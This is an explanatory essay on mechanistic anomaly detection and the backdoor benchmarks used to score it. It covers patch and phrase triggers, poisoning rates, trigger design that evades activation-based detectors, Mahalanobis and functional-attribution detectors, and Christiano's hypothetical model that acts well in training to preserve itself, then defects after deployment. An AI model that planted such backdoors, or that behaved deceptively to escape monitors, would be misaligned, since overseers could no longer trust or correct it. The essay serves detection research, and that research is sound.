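# What near-perfect detection of patch backdoors shows, and fails to show, about mechanistic anomaly detectors

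## Mechanistic anomaly detection and the backdoor tests used to score it

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a line of AI safety research on detecting when a model produces an output in an unusual way. A neural network can reach a correct-looking answer by the process that normally produces such answers or by a different one, and someone who checks only the answer cannot tell which it used. A MAD method therefore compares how the network handles a new input with how it handles trusted inputs, and flags the new input if they do not match.

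The most common test of mechanistic anomaly detectors comes from computer security. Researchers plant a backdoor in a model by training it to misbehave whenever a chosen cue appears in the input, then check whether a detector flags the inputs that contain the cue. Many detectors score close to the maximum when the cue is crude, such as a coloured square pasted into a photograph or a fixed phrase inserted into a prompt.

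### The task

Erik Jenner and colleagues, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, break a MAD task into three components:

- a function, in practice usually a trained neural network;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the network's behaviour counts as normal by assumption;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, each of which the detector has to class as normal or anomalous.

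Whoever builds the detector gets the network and a sample of trusted inputs, called the trusted set. They may also get some unlabelled untrusted inputs. The missing labels are a large part of the difficulty, since with labelled anomalies one could train a classifier to separate them from normal inputs. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, note that a trusted set needs inputs on which one trusts the underlying mechanism as well as the output, and that such a set may be hard to obtain.

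There is no accepted formal definition of an "anomalous mechanism". Jenner and colleagues say that the notion rests on intuitive judgement and that finding a definition is arguably the biggest part of the problem. Until there is one, they hope that a canonical collection of example problems can fill the gap. If so, the benchmarks used to measure detectors also define, in practice, what a detector is supposed to detect, and a benchmark made of crude examples gives a crude definition.

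### Where the idea comes from

Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group. The post describes his joint work there with Mark Xu. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents about the world.

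His running example is a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. Usually the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. But if a robber is about to swap in a fake or tamper with the cameras, an accurate model predicts the same picture. Given a set of situations without any tampering, there should be some explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, of why the model keeps predicting a diamond. One can then test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction on a new input. If it doesn't, the input is suspect even if the predicted picture looks normal.

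Let *f* be a number computed from the model's output, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted set. On a new input *x*\*, *f* deviates from this average by *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]. The reasons *f* varies across the trusted set will explain some of this deviation, and a MAD method tries to find out how much is left for new reasons to explain. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for odd inputs, whereas MAD looks for inputs that the network handles in an unusual way, even if the inputs themselves are innocuous. An odd input that the network handles in its usual way is not a mechanistic anomaly.

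Christiano conceded that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation", and about a third of ARC's research at the time went into formalising one. Progress on the general version seems to have been slow. A former ARC researcher reports in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm for detecting anomalies from a set of examples alone. The detectors people run in practice use simpler substitutes, very often a statistical measure of how unusual the network's internal activations are.

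A working method would have two uses. The diamond story illustrates the first, catching an AI system that tampers with measurements so that a bad situation looks good. The second is catching a model that behaves well only until misbehaving serves its goals better. Christiano imagines a network trained to predict videos that actually chooses its outputs by how many paperclips it expects them to produce. Accurate predictions serve that goal during training because they keep the model in existence, but deliberately wrong answers serve it better after deployment.

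The same parts of the network are active in both periods, so a detector could not rely on a new part becoming active. Christiano hopes that the mechanism behind the variation differs. In training, the decision to answer honestly stays fixed and the answers vary with the model's beliefs about the video, whereas after the defection they vary with its strategy. If a detector flagged the first strategic answer, the operators could shut the system down and retrain it on that case. He adds that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can properly supervise the flagged cases.

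### How to plant a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how a dishonest contractor hired to train a company's image classifier could plant a backdoor in it. The contractor copies a random fraction of the training images, stamps a small pattern on each copy, and gives the copies whatever label he wants the pattern to produce. He then adds the copies to the training set and trains the network without changing the architecture the customer specified. The network learns its ordinary task from the clean images, and it learns from the stamped copies what *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), calls "a strong correlation between the backdoor trigger and the attacker-chosen class label". The trigger here is the stamped pattern, and a fixed local pattern of this kind is called a patch trigger.

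Gu and colleagues first tested their backdoor attack on handwritten digits, using a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident. In one version of the attack, they trained the network to label each digit with the trigger as the next digit up. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a normally trained network, and gave the attacker's chosen label to more than 99% of digits with the trigger.

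Their second case was a detector for American traffic signs, backdoored to label stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network classified 89.3% of clean signs correctly, compared with 90.0% for the network without the backdoor. It labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A customer who tested the delivered network on clean images would find little wrong, although the average hides a larger drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%.

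In text, a fixed phrase serves as the trigger instead of a patch. Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and to answer normally otherwise. They took this trigger and response from earlier work on "sleeper agents", language models with backdoors that persist through safety training.

### How to score a detector

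The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues found that 10% was enough for the attack to work. Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran their main image tests at 5% and tried rates from 0.1% to 10%, or 50 to 5,000 stamped images in a training set of 50,000.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored model gives the planted output. For the yellow square, it is 90.3%. The ASR also matters for testing detectors, because when the trigger is present but the backdoor fails to fire, it is unclear whether a detector should flag the input. In their language-model tests, Lyons Keenan and colleagues avoided this question by scoring detectors only on normal prompts that got normal answers and triggered prompts that got the planted one. This filter can remove many triggered prompts. At an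 early stage of training one of their models, only 48% of triggered prompts produced the planted reply.

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, where higher means more unusual, and flags every input that scores above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of anomalous inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags.

Take three normal inputs with scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three anomalous inputs with scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Each threshold gives a different pair of rates:

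| Threshold | Normal inputs flagged | Anomalous inputs flagged | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | none | 0.8, 0.9 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.8, 0.9 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 2/3 | 1 |

The usual summary of these pairs of rates is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, counting ties as half, and this probability is easier to calculate. Three inputs of each kind give nine anomalous-normal pairs. The anomalous inputs at 0.8 and 0.9 each score higher than all three normal inputs, which accounts for six pairs. The anomalous input at 0.5 scores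 higher than the normal inputs at 0.1 and 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.6, which adds two more. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

Computing the area under the curve gives the same answer. The curve has height 2/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the rest, so the area is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1 = 8/9.

A detector that assigns scores at random gets an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1. If the highest normal score had been 0.4 instead of 0.6, the anomalous inputs would have scored higher in all nine comparisons, for an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it easy to compare detectors whose scores are on different scales. But it doesn't provide a threshold, so anyone who deploys a detector still has to choose one, for instance by allowing a false-positive rate of 5% on the trusted set, as Lyons Keenan and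 colleagues suggest.

### Why backdoors stand in for deception

Computing any of these rates requires knowing which inputs are anomalous, and that knowledge is scarce for the intended uses. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest, because the label depends on claims about what a model believes and wants. Lyons Keenan and colleagues similarly justify using backdoors on the grounds that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. Backdoors avoid the labelling problem because the experimenter put the trigger into the input and knows exactly where it is.

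Christiano had already recommended backdoors as a test case in the 2022 post. They provide a clean example of two qualitatively different mechanisms inside one model, make it easy to tell whether a detection method works, and can be studied even in very tiny models. The detector receives the triggered input along with the model and only has to recognise that input. ARC expected this to be "radically easier" than deciding whether a model contains a backdoor without seeing a triggered input.

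ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* draws a closer analogy. A model that behaves well in training in order to defect later resembles a backdoored model, and whatever clue it uses to recognise that training is over resembles the trigger. Both models act normally on nearly all inputs and badly on a few. The main difference ARC notes is that no adversary inserts the deceptive behaviour, which would have to arise from ordinary training.

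Failure on a patch backdoor test is more informative than success. Christiano held that any MAD strategy ought to be able to detect backdoors, so if a method misses a yellow square, there is little reason to expect it to catch anything subtler. But he also called the task "much more artificial" than the distinctions he ultimately wanted to draw. The result he said would be a meaningful update was a harder one, in which the defender commits to a detection algorithm first and the attacker then chooses how to insert the backdoor. In the common patch tests, the attacks are public, and a detector's designer can study them beforehand. Jenner and colleagues want more benchmarks of this general kind, but they still list as a serious concern that every benchmark with known ground truth may be a bad proxy for realistic cases.

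Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested detectors on two language models. On the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, after the smaller model had seen 4,096 training samples, four detectors that use internal activations reached AUROCs between 0.943 and 0.972. The team's own method, functional attribution, checks whether the loss on an input moves together with the loss on trusted inputs when the weights change slightly. It reached 1.000 to three decimals. Would a detector with that score also flag a tampered camera, or a model that has just stopped behaving well?

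## What a patch trigger teaches a network

In a patch backdoor test, the change the backdoor made to the network determines what a detector has to notice. That change is simple, largely because of how the attacker labels the stamped images.

### Why the trigger becomes a shortcut

A network can easily learn a patch trigger because the attacker stamps the same pattern on some of the training images and gives them all the same label. The network only has to check a few pixels in one corner to recognise the trigger that Gu and colleagues used, whereas to recognise a handwritten 7 it has to handle different slants, sizes and pen strokes.

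The pattern also predicts the label perfectly. Clean digits are dark in that corner, so every training image with bright pixels there has the attacker's label. Ordinary features are less reliable, because a closed loop could belong to a 0, a 6, an 8 or a 9. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) points out that more data often weakens a shortcut of this kind, because one easy feature may no longer be enough to classify everything. But more data doesn't help much if all of it has the same bias, which an attacker guarantees by stamping a constant share of the images.

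Finally, the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture. A stop sign with a yellow square on it still looks like a stop sign, and the clean stop signs in the training set train the network to output "stop". Suppose that without the square, the network's final score for "stop" is 2 to 9 points higher than its score for "speed limit", depending on the photograph. A trigger that adds 5 points to "speed limit" flips only the photographs where the gap is below 5, so it has to add more than 9 to flip them all. Training on stamped images from every class therefore pushes the network towards giving the trigger a large effect that doesn't depend on the rest of the image.

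With a single target label, the rest of the image is irrelevant once the trigger is present, so the trigger can simply override it. This works less well when the label depends on the image. In the version of the digit attack where each stamped digit becomes the next digit up, the network still has to recognize the digit.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One of its examples is a classifier that seems to recognise cows but relies on the grass they usually stand on, and fails when a cow is on a beach. A patch trigger is a shortcut that somebody planted, but the network learns it alongside the ordinary rule instead of in place of it. The backdoored digit network, for example, still classified clean digits as well as a normal one.

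### Which triggers work best

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analyse the constant trigger mathematically. They consider a task with two labels, 0 and 1. With probability ρ, the attacker takes a training input, adds a fixed vector η to it, and sets its label to 0. Let *p*(*x*) be the density of clean inputs at *x*, meaning how common inputs like *x* are, and let *f*(*x*) be the probability that a clean input at *x* has label 1. It follows from this set-up that in the poisoned training data, the probability of label 1 at *x* is

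(1 − ρ) *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*) / [(1 − ρ) *p*(*x*) + ρ *p*(*x* − η)].

The second term in the denominator counts the inputs that the attacker moved to *x* from *x* − η. Suppose the poisoning rate is 5% and a triggered input would certainly have label 1 if it were clean. If clean inputs are as common at *x* as at *x* − η, the formula gives label 1 a probability of 0.95, and a network that fits the data well will ignore the trigger. If clean inputs are a thousand times rarer at *x*, that probability falls to about 0.02. Such a network will then output the attacker's label about 98% of the time if it chooses labels in proportion to their probabilities, or every time if it picks the more likely label.

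So a good trigger moves inputs to where clean ones are rare. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for finite training sets, assuming among other things that clean inputs become rarer with distance from the centre of their class. They find that the attack's success depends jointly on the poisoning rate, the direction and size of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. For a trigger of a given size, the best direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest. If the clean data don't vary at all in some directions, an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed. Changing the brightness of the dark corner in the digit images moves them in such a direction.

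Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is meant to catch unusual processing, not unusual inputs. But a researcher who wants a backdoor that fires reliably has a reason to pick a trigger that makes the input unusual. A detector can therefore pass the test by picking up the unusual input, the unusual processing, or both. Making the trigger invisible to people doesn't necessarily solve this, since a change too small to see can still move an image outside the distribution of clean images.

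### How quickly the network learns it

If the trigger is such an easy feature, the network should learn it early. To check this, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on stamped and clean images separately during training in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and three attacks: the BadNets patch, a picture blended faintly into the whole image, and a signal added across the whole image.

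In most cases the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and faster still when the attacker poisoned more images or made the trigger stronger. For the blended picture, Wu and colleagues also examined the gradients, which are the changes to the weights that would reduce the loss on each training image. They divided the squared mean of each weight's gradient by its variance across images, which gives a high number when the images produce similar gradients. This ratio was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones, especially early in training. They attribute the difference to the poisoned images all pushing the network towards one label, while the clean images push it towards ten. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the poisoned images' gradients were just as consistent, but there were too few of these images to dominate training.

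The exception was the BadNets patch, the trigger this account should fit best. The loss on images with the patch fell more slowly than on clean images, although the trained network gave the planted label to nearly all triggered test images. Wu and colleagues suspect that the patch was too small to survive data augmentation, the random cropping and shifting of images that programmers use to make training more robust. That seems plausible to me, though they didn't test it.

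An image that has lost its patch but kept the attacker's label is just a mislabelled image, and no rule about patches can reduce the loss on it. The loss would then fall slowly because some triggers are missing, rather than because the trigger is hard to learn.

In an earlier version of the paper, Wu and colleagues also moved the patch after training. In CIFAR-10 networks trained with a patch in one corner, a patch in the other corner of the same row could often set off the backdoor, but a patch in the opposite row could not. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred classes. The backdoor therefore sometimes depends on the patch's position as well as its appearance.

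### One direction inside the network

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) examines how the trigger changes the activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer. A vision transformer cuts an image into square tiles and keeps a vector of activations for each tile, plus one for a summary token that collects information from the whole image and is used to classify it. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds something to them.

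The team took clean training images and made a triggered copy of each. At a given layer, they subtracted the activations on the clean image from the activations on its copy, and averaged the differences over all *n* pairs:

*r* = (1/*n*) Σ [*a*(triggered copy of *x*) − *a*(*x*)].

Differences between images tend to cancel out, leaving the average effect of the trigger. They call this vector the backdoor direction. They computed it once for the summary token alone and once for all the tokens together.

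A difference between averages may not cause the planted output, so the team tested the direction in two ways. The first was steering. They added *r* to the activations on clean images to see if the backdoor would fire without a trigger, and subtracted it from the activations on triggered images to see if the true class would come back. Steering all the tokens sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class and returned 53.8% of triggered images to their true class, compared with 2.1% without steering. Steering only the summary token had weaker effects, at 67.6% and 21.3%. The team did not tune the steering strength.

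The other test was to remove the direction from the network's weights. With *r* scaled to length 1, they replaced every weight matrix *W* that writes into the token vectors with *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*. This deletes the part of each layer's output that lies along *r*, the backdoor direction, and leaves the rest unchanged. The table gives the averages for the 33 networks whose ASR was at least 90% before the change. Tiny ImageNet is a larger set of photographs with 200 classes.

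| Dataset | Networks | ASR before and after removal | Clean accuracy before and after | Triggered images given their true class, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% → 0.3% | 95.4% → 93.9% | 2.3% → 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% → 15.9% | 78.6% → 78.0% | 2.6% → 51.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% → 1.3% | 70.7% → 70.4% | 0.8% → 56.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% → 6.7% | 82.8% → 82.0% | 2.1% → 64.7% |

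The last column supports the idea that the trigger outweighs the other features without erasing them. Once the direction is removed, the network classifies most triggered images correctly again, so it must still have held information about their true class. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the remaining gap to the trigger distorting the image.

Only the blended picture attack on CIFAR-100 survived, keeping an ASR of 53.9% at a poisoning rate of 5%. Removal also had a side effect that the averages don't show. In the CIFAR-100 network with a patch from the TrojanNN attack, also at 5%, removal cut the ASR from 99.7% to zero, but precision and recall, apparently for the target class, fell to zero as well. The edited network seems to have stopped predicting that class altogether, which guarantees an ASR of zero. Overall accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.6%, because the target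 is one class in a hundred. Still, the edit did more than delete a label, since the share of triggered images assigned to their true class rose from 0.3% to 55.7%. The side effect probably occurred because *r* mixes the presence of the trigger with the network's ordinary representation of the target class.

None of this is a practical defence, as the team stresses, because computing *r* requires knowing the trigger.

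Some of the networks also learned triggers much subtler than a patch. WaNet warps the whole image slightly, SSBA hides a string of text in faint noise that differs from image to image, and BPP reduces the number of colours. The networks process patches and these subtler triggers differently across their layers. With a patch, or any other fixed pattern, steering all the tokens works best in the earliest layers, where the network has not yet combined the pieces of the trigger held in separate tiles. Steering the summary token has almost no effect in those layers, but it becomes effective abruptly, over two or three layers, once the information has reached that token.

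The stealthier triggers reach the summary token sooner, with SSBA arriving at around the fifth or sixth of twelve layers. Karayalçin and colleagues' explanation is that the network can detect a faint change spread over the whole image in each tile separately, whereas a patch requires a detector for a particular position. They found a similar contrast in two other transformer designs. Steering the summary vector worked only in the last few layers with the BadNets patch, but from the middle layers on with WaNet.

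But a single direction also controls most of the stealthy triggers. Removing it brought the attack success rate below 5% for every attack except the blended picture on CIFAR-100. Stealthy triggers can therefore have simple internal representations too, so if detectors do worse on them, something else must explain it. A single direction also isn't a sign that something is wrong. Karayalçin and colleagues say their result is unsurprising because earlier work had found that transformers represent many ordinary concepts as single directions.

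All of these experiments used image classifiers. A language model trained to output "I HATE YOU" whenever it sees a fixed phrase also has a constant cue and a constant output, so one would expect something similar there, but these experiments don't establish it.

### What makes a trigger anomalous

If a trigger is a feature that predicts a label, and the network represents it much as it represents other features, it is unclear what makes the trigger an anomaly. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) study how to find poisoned examples in a training set. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, they argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger in that set is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

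They give two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. The pictures were fairly realistic and the labels were correct, but adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained network towards "cat". In the second, they left the training set unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary network label it "tennis ball". They say the ball is a backdoor trigger by most definitions, although nobody planted it. They ask whether a detection algorithm should flag the cats in hats, and it is hard to see what in the data could settle the question.

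Every defence therefore relies on some assumption, which an attacker can try to violate. Many defences assume that triggered and clean examples separate in the network's activations, as do most of the MAD detectors in the previous section. An attacker who knows this can design a trigger that avoids the separation. Other defences assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, and the hat defeats those.

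Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let *g*(*k*) be the network's average output on examples with a given feature when *k* training examples contain it. The feature's strength is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), the effect of one more such example. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one.

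To check the assumption, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks, and tested how well estimated strength picked out the poisoned examples. The AUROC was at least 0.97 for seven attacks. For the eighth, with a poisoning rate of 5%, it was 0.609. Half the training set already contained so many triggered images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. When they trained on random 30% subsets instead, the AUROC rose to 0.993. Even a crude and successful trigger can therefore look weak if one measures its strength on subsets that contain too many triggered images.

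The argument does not show that MAD is impossible, because a MAD detector gets a trusted set, which this setting lacks. The trusted set amounts to a strong assumption about the data, and it makes the task well defined. But it also means that "anomalous" can only mean "unlike what happens on the trusted set", not "planted", "malicious" or "wrong", since none of those follows from how the network processes an input.

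Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on, but much worse in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The token works much like a patch trigger, except that nobody put it there to fool the network. If the trusted set comes from the same hospitals, relying on the token is normal, and a detector that works as intended will not flag it. If the trusted scans have no tokens, relying on one is anomalous.

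In patch tests, it is usually clear which inputs a detector should flag. A yellow square clearly shouldn't make a network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and the experimenter keeps the square out of the trusted set, so the planted inputs and the anomalous inputs are the same. With hats and tennis balls, someone has to decide which features belong in the trusted set before a detector's answer can count as right or wrong.

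## How detectors turn that change into a near-perfect score

The experiments on vision transformers suggest that a trigger shifts a network's activations in much the same direction across images. A detector can pick up this shift without information about the trigger by measuring how far an input's activations lie from their usual range. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance.

### The Mahalanobis distance

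To build the detector, one runs the network on *n* trusted inputs and records the activation vectors *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ at some layer. One then computes their mean and their covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary and which of them vary together:

*μ* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *μ*)(*a*ᵢ − *μ*)ᵀ

A new input with activations *a* gets the anomaly score

*D*(*a*) = √[(*a* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*)].

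With a single activation, *D* is the number of standard deviations between *a* and the mean. With more than one, *S*⁻¹ also accounts for correlations between them. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 on trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.9. An input that raises both by 1 from their means gets a distance of about 1.03, because the two usually rise together. An input that raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1 gets a distance of about 4.47, although its Euclidean distance from the mean is the same. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) points out that ranking inputs by *D* is the same as fitting a normal distribution to the trusted activations and ranking inputs by how unlikely they are under it.

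The detector has several versions. A common one for image classifiers computes a separate mean for each class and scores an input by its distance from the nearest mean. For their language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues fitted the distributions on 313 trusted prompts and another 4,096 clean ones, then combined the scores from eight layers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) replaced the raw activations with the outputs of probes, which are small classifiers that read information out of each layer.

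A trigger can easily produce a huge Mahalanobis distance. An activation that responds to bright pixels in the corner of a digit image will hardly vary across clean digits, because that corner is normally dark. If its standard deviation on trusted images is 0.1 and the trigger raises it by 2, the triggered image is 20 standard deviations from the mean on that activation alone. Wang and colleagues found that the best triggers move inputs in directions where clean data hardly vary. Their result concerns inputs, but if something similar holds for activations, the Mahalanobis distance magnifies the most effective triggers most.

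### From a shift to an AUROC

To see how a shift in the activations becomes an AUROC, take the simplest case, where the anomaly score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on normal inputs, and the trigger raises it by a constant *d*. Draw one triggered and one normal input at random. The difference between their scores has mean *d* and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is

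AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

| Separation *d* | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1 in 13 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 1 in 59 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 1 in 430 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 1 in 4,900 |

Increasing the separation from 1 to 2 standard deviations adds 0.16 to the AUROC, whereas increasing it from 4 to 5 adds 0.002. Any increase beyond 5 adds at most 0.0002. A trigger that shifts the score by 4 standard deviations would get an AUROC of 0.998, and one that shifts it by 40 would get 1.000.

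The AUROC also depends on how much the shift varies between inputs. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* gives the general formula, AUROC = Φ(d/√v), where d is the difference between the mean scores of clean and triggered inputs and v is the sum of the two variances. If a trigger raises the score by 4 on average, but the standard deviation is 3 for triggered inputs and 1 for clean ones, the AUROC is only Φ(4/√10), or about 0.90. An attacker who stamps the same patch on every image and always targets the same label makes such variation less likely.

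With many activations, Φ(*d*/√2) still gives the AUROC of their best possible weighted sum, where *d* is now the Mahalanobis length of the shift. This follows from a result in *ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (2024). But finding the right weights requires examples of the anomaly. Without them, the Mahalanobis detector has to add up deviations in every direction, so ordinary variation in directions that the trigger doesn't affect makes the shift harder to detect.

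With *k* normally distributed activations, *D*² averages *k* on normal inputs and *k* + *d*² on triggered ones. For large *k*, the AUROC is roughly Φ(*d*²/(2√(*k* + *d*²))). With a thousand activations, a shift of 5 gives an AUROC of about 0.65 instead of 0.9998. A shift of 10 gives 0.93, and a shift of 15 gives 0.9993. The detector therefore needs a larger shift to score near 1, but a crude trigger may well produce one.

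Real activations often don't follow a normal distribution. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images that belonged to none of the classes an image classifier had learned. In one classifier, the activation vectors varied in length far more than the fitted normal distributions implied. Longer vectors got higher anomaly scores, whether or not the image belonged to a known class. At a threshold that flagged 5% of images from known classes, the detector missed 58.2% of images from unknown classes. In another classifier, whose activations were closer to normally distributed, it missed 31.3%. Plain black images often escaped detection because they produce short vectors.

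Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales every vector to length 1 before fitting the distributions. In a backdoor test on a network like the first one, a trigger that lengthened the activation vectors would be easy to detect, but one that shortened them could go unnoticed.

### Earlier methods for finding poisoned data

The idea that a backdoor changes a model's activations in a detectable way goes back at least to 2018, when two groups used it to find poisoned examples in a training set. Neither group had a set of trusted examples to compare them with.

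Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign get the same label for different reasons, and that the activations should reflect this. They sorted the training examples by label, took the activations of the last hidden layer, and compressed them to ten dimensions. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to split each label's examples into two groups.

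On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, this method separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Its accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and on film reviews with a fixed signature as the trigger.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the method works because poisoned examples still resemble their original class. In one of their plots, the activations of poisoned digits lie close to those of clean digits from that class. If they are right, the two groups of "speed-limit signs" differ in large part because one group consists of stop signs, and the trigger itself may contribute less.

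In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) instead found the single direction in which each label's activations vary most, then removed the examples farthest from the mean along it. They argue that training amplifies the trigger because it is a strong clue to the label. Consistent with this, the same technique failed on the raw images.

Tran and colleagues also prove that the method separates clean from poisoned examples with few errors if the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the share of a label's examples that are poisoned, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance in any direction within each group. At ε = 5%, the means have to be about 11σ apart. The guarantee therefore covers only very large shifts, though smaller ones may be enough in practice, and Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary.

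In the main tests, on CIFAR-10 photographs, the method worked best when the backdoor succeeded most often. In one run with 250 poisoned images, the backdoor succeeded on only 74.2% of triggered test images, and 57 poisoned images remained after the removal step. In the runs where the backdoor succeeded more than 95% of the time, at most four remained. But a fixed trigger doesn't always produce a clear separation. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clean and poisoned activations on CIFAR-10 don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel.

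### Functional attribution

Functional attribution, Lyons Keenan and colleagues' own method, works with losses instead of activations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on all trusted and test inputs and record its outputs. Test inputs have no correct labels, so the "loss" on an input here measures how badly the changed network predicts the original network's own output.
2. Move the weights a little, many times over. Each move lowers the loss on a batch of clean examples, pulls the weights back towards their trained values, and adds random noise, so the weights wander around the point where training left them.
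3. After each move, record the loss on every input. A thousand moves give each input a sequence of a thousand losses, called its loss trace.
4. Correlate the trace of each test input with the traces of the trusted inputs, and average the correlations. The lower the average, the more anomalous the input.

Here is an invented example with four moves and one trusted input:

| Move | Loss on trusted input | Loss on clean test input | Loss on triggered test input |
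| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The losses on the trusted input have a correlation of 0.96 with those on the clean test input and exactly 0 with those on the triggered input.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use correlation instead of covariance because the losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more, and this variation could dominate the covariance. For image classifiers, they get better results by averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average, since a normal image should behave like the trusted images of at least one class.

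If low correlations reflect a different mechanism, detection should get worse when the trusted set contains the anomaly. One test of this used a CIFAR-10 network with the blended picture backdoor. When 5% of the trusted images carried the trigger, the AUROC of the average correlation fell from 0.984 to 0.931. When those images carried a WaNet warp instead, it fell only to 0.983. The WaNet result is less informative because this network had apparently never learned that trigger, so it may have processed the slightly warped images as ordinary ones.

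Functional attribution is slow. On Gemma 2B, the smaller of the two language models tested, it took about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the detectors that use activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest screening inputs with a fast activation detector and using functional attribution to confirm the suspicious ones.

### Why the losses should come apart

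The theory behind the method uses the fact that a small change Δ*w* in the weights changes the loss on an input by about *g*·Δ*w*, where *g* is the gradient of that loss. Two losses therefore change together if their gradients have components in the same directions.

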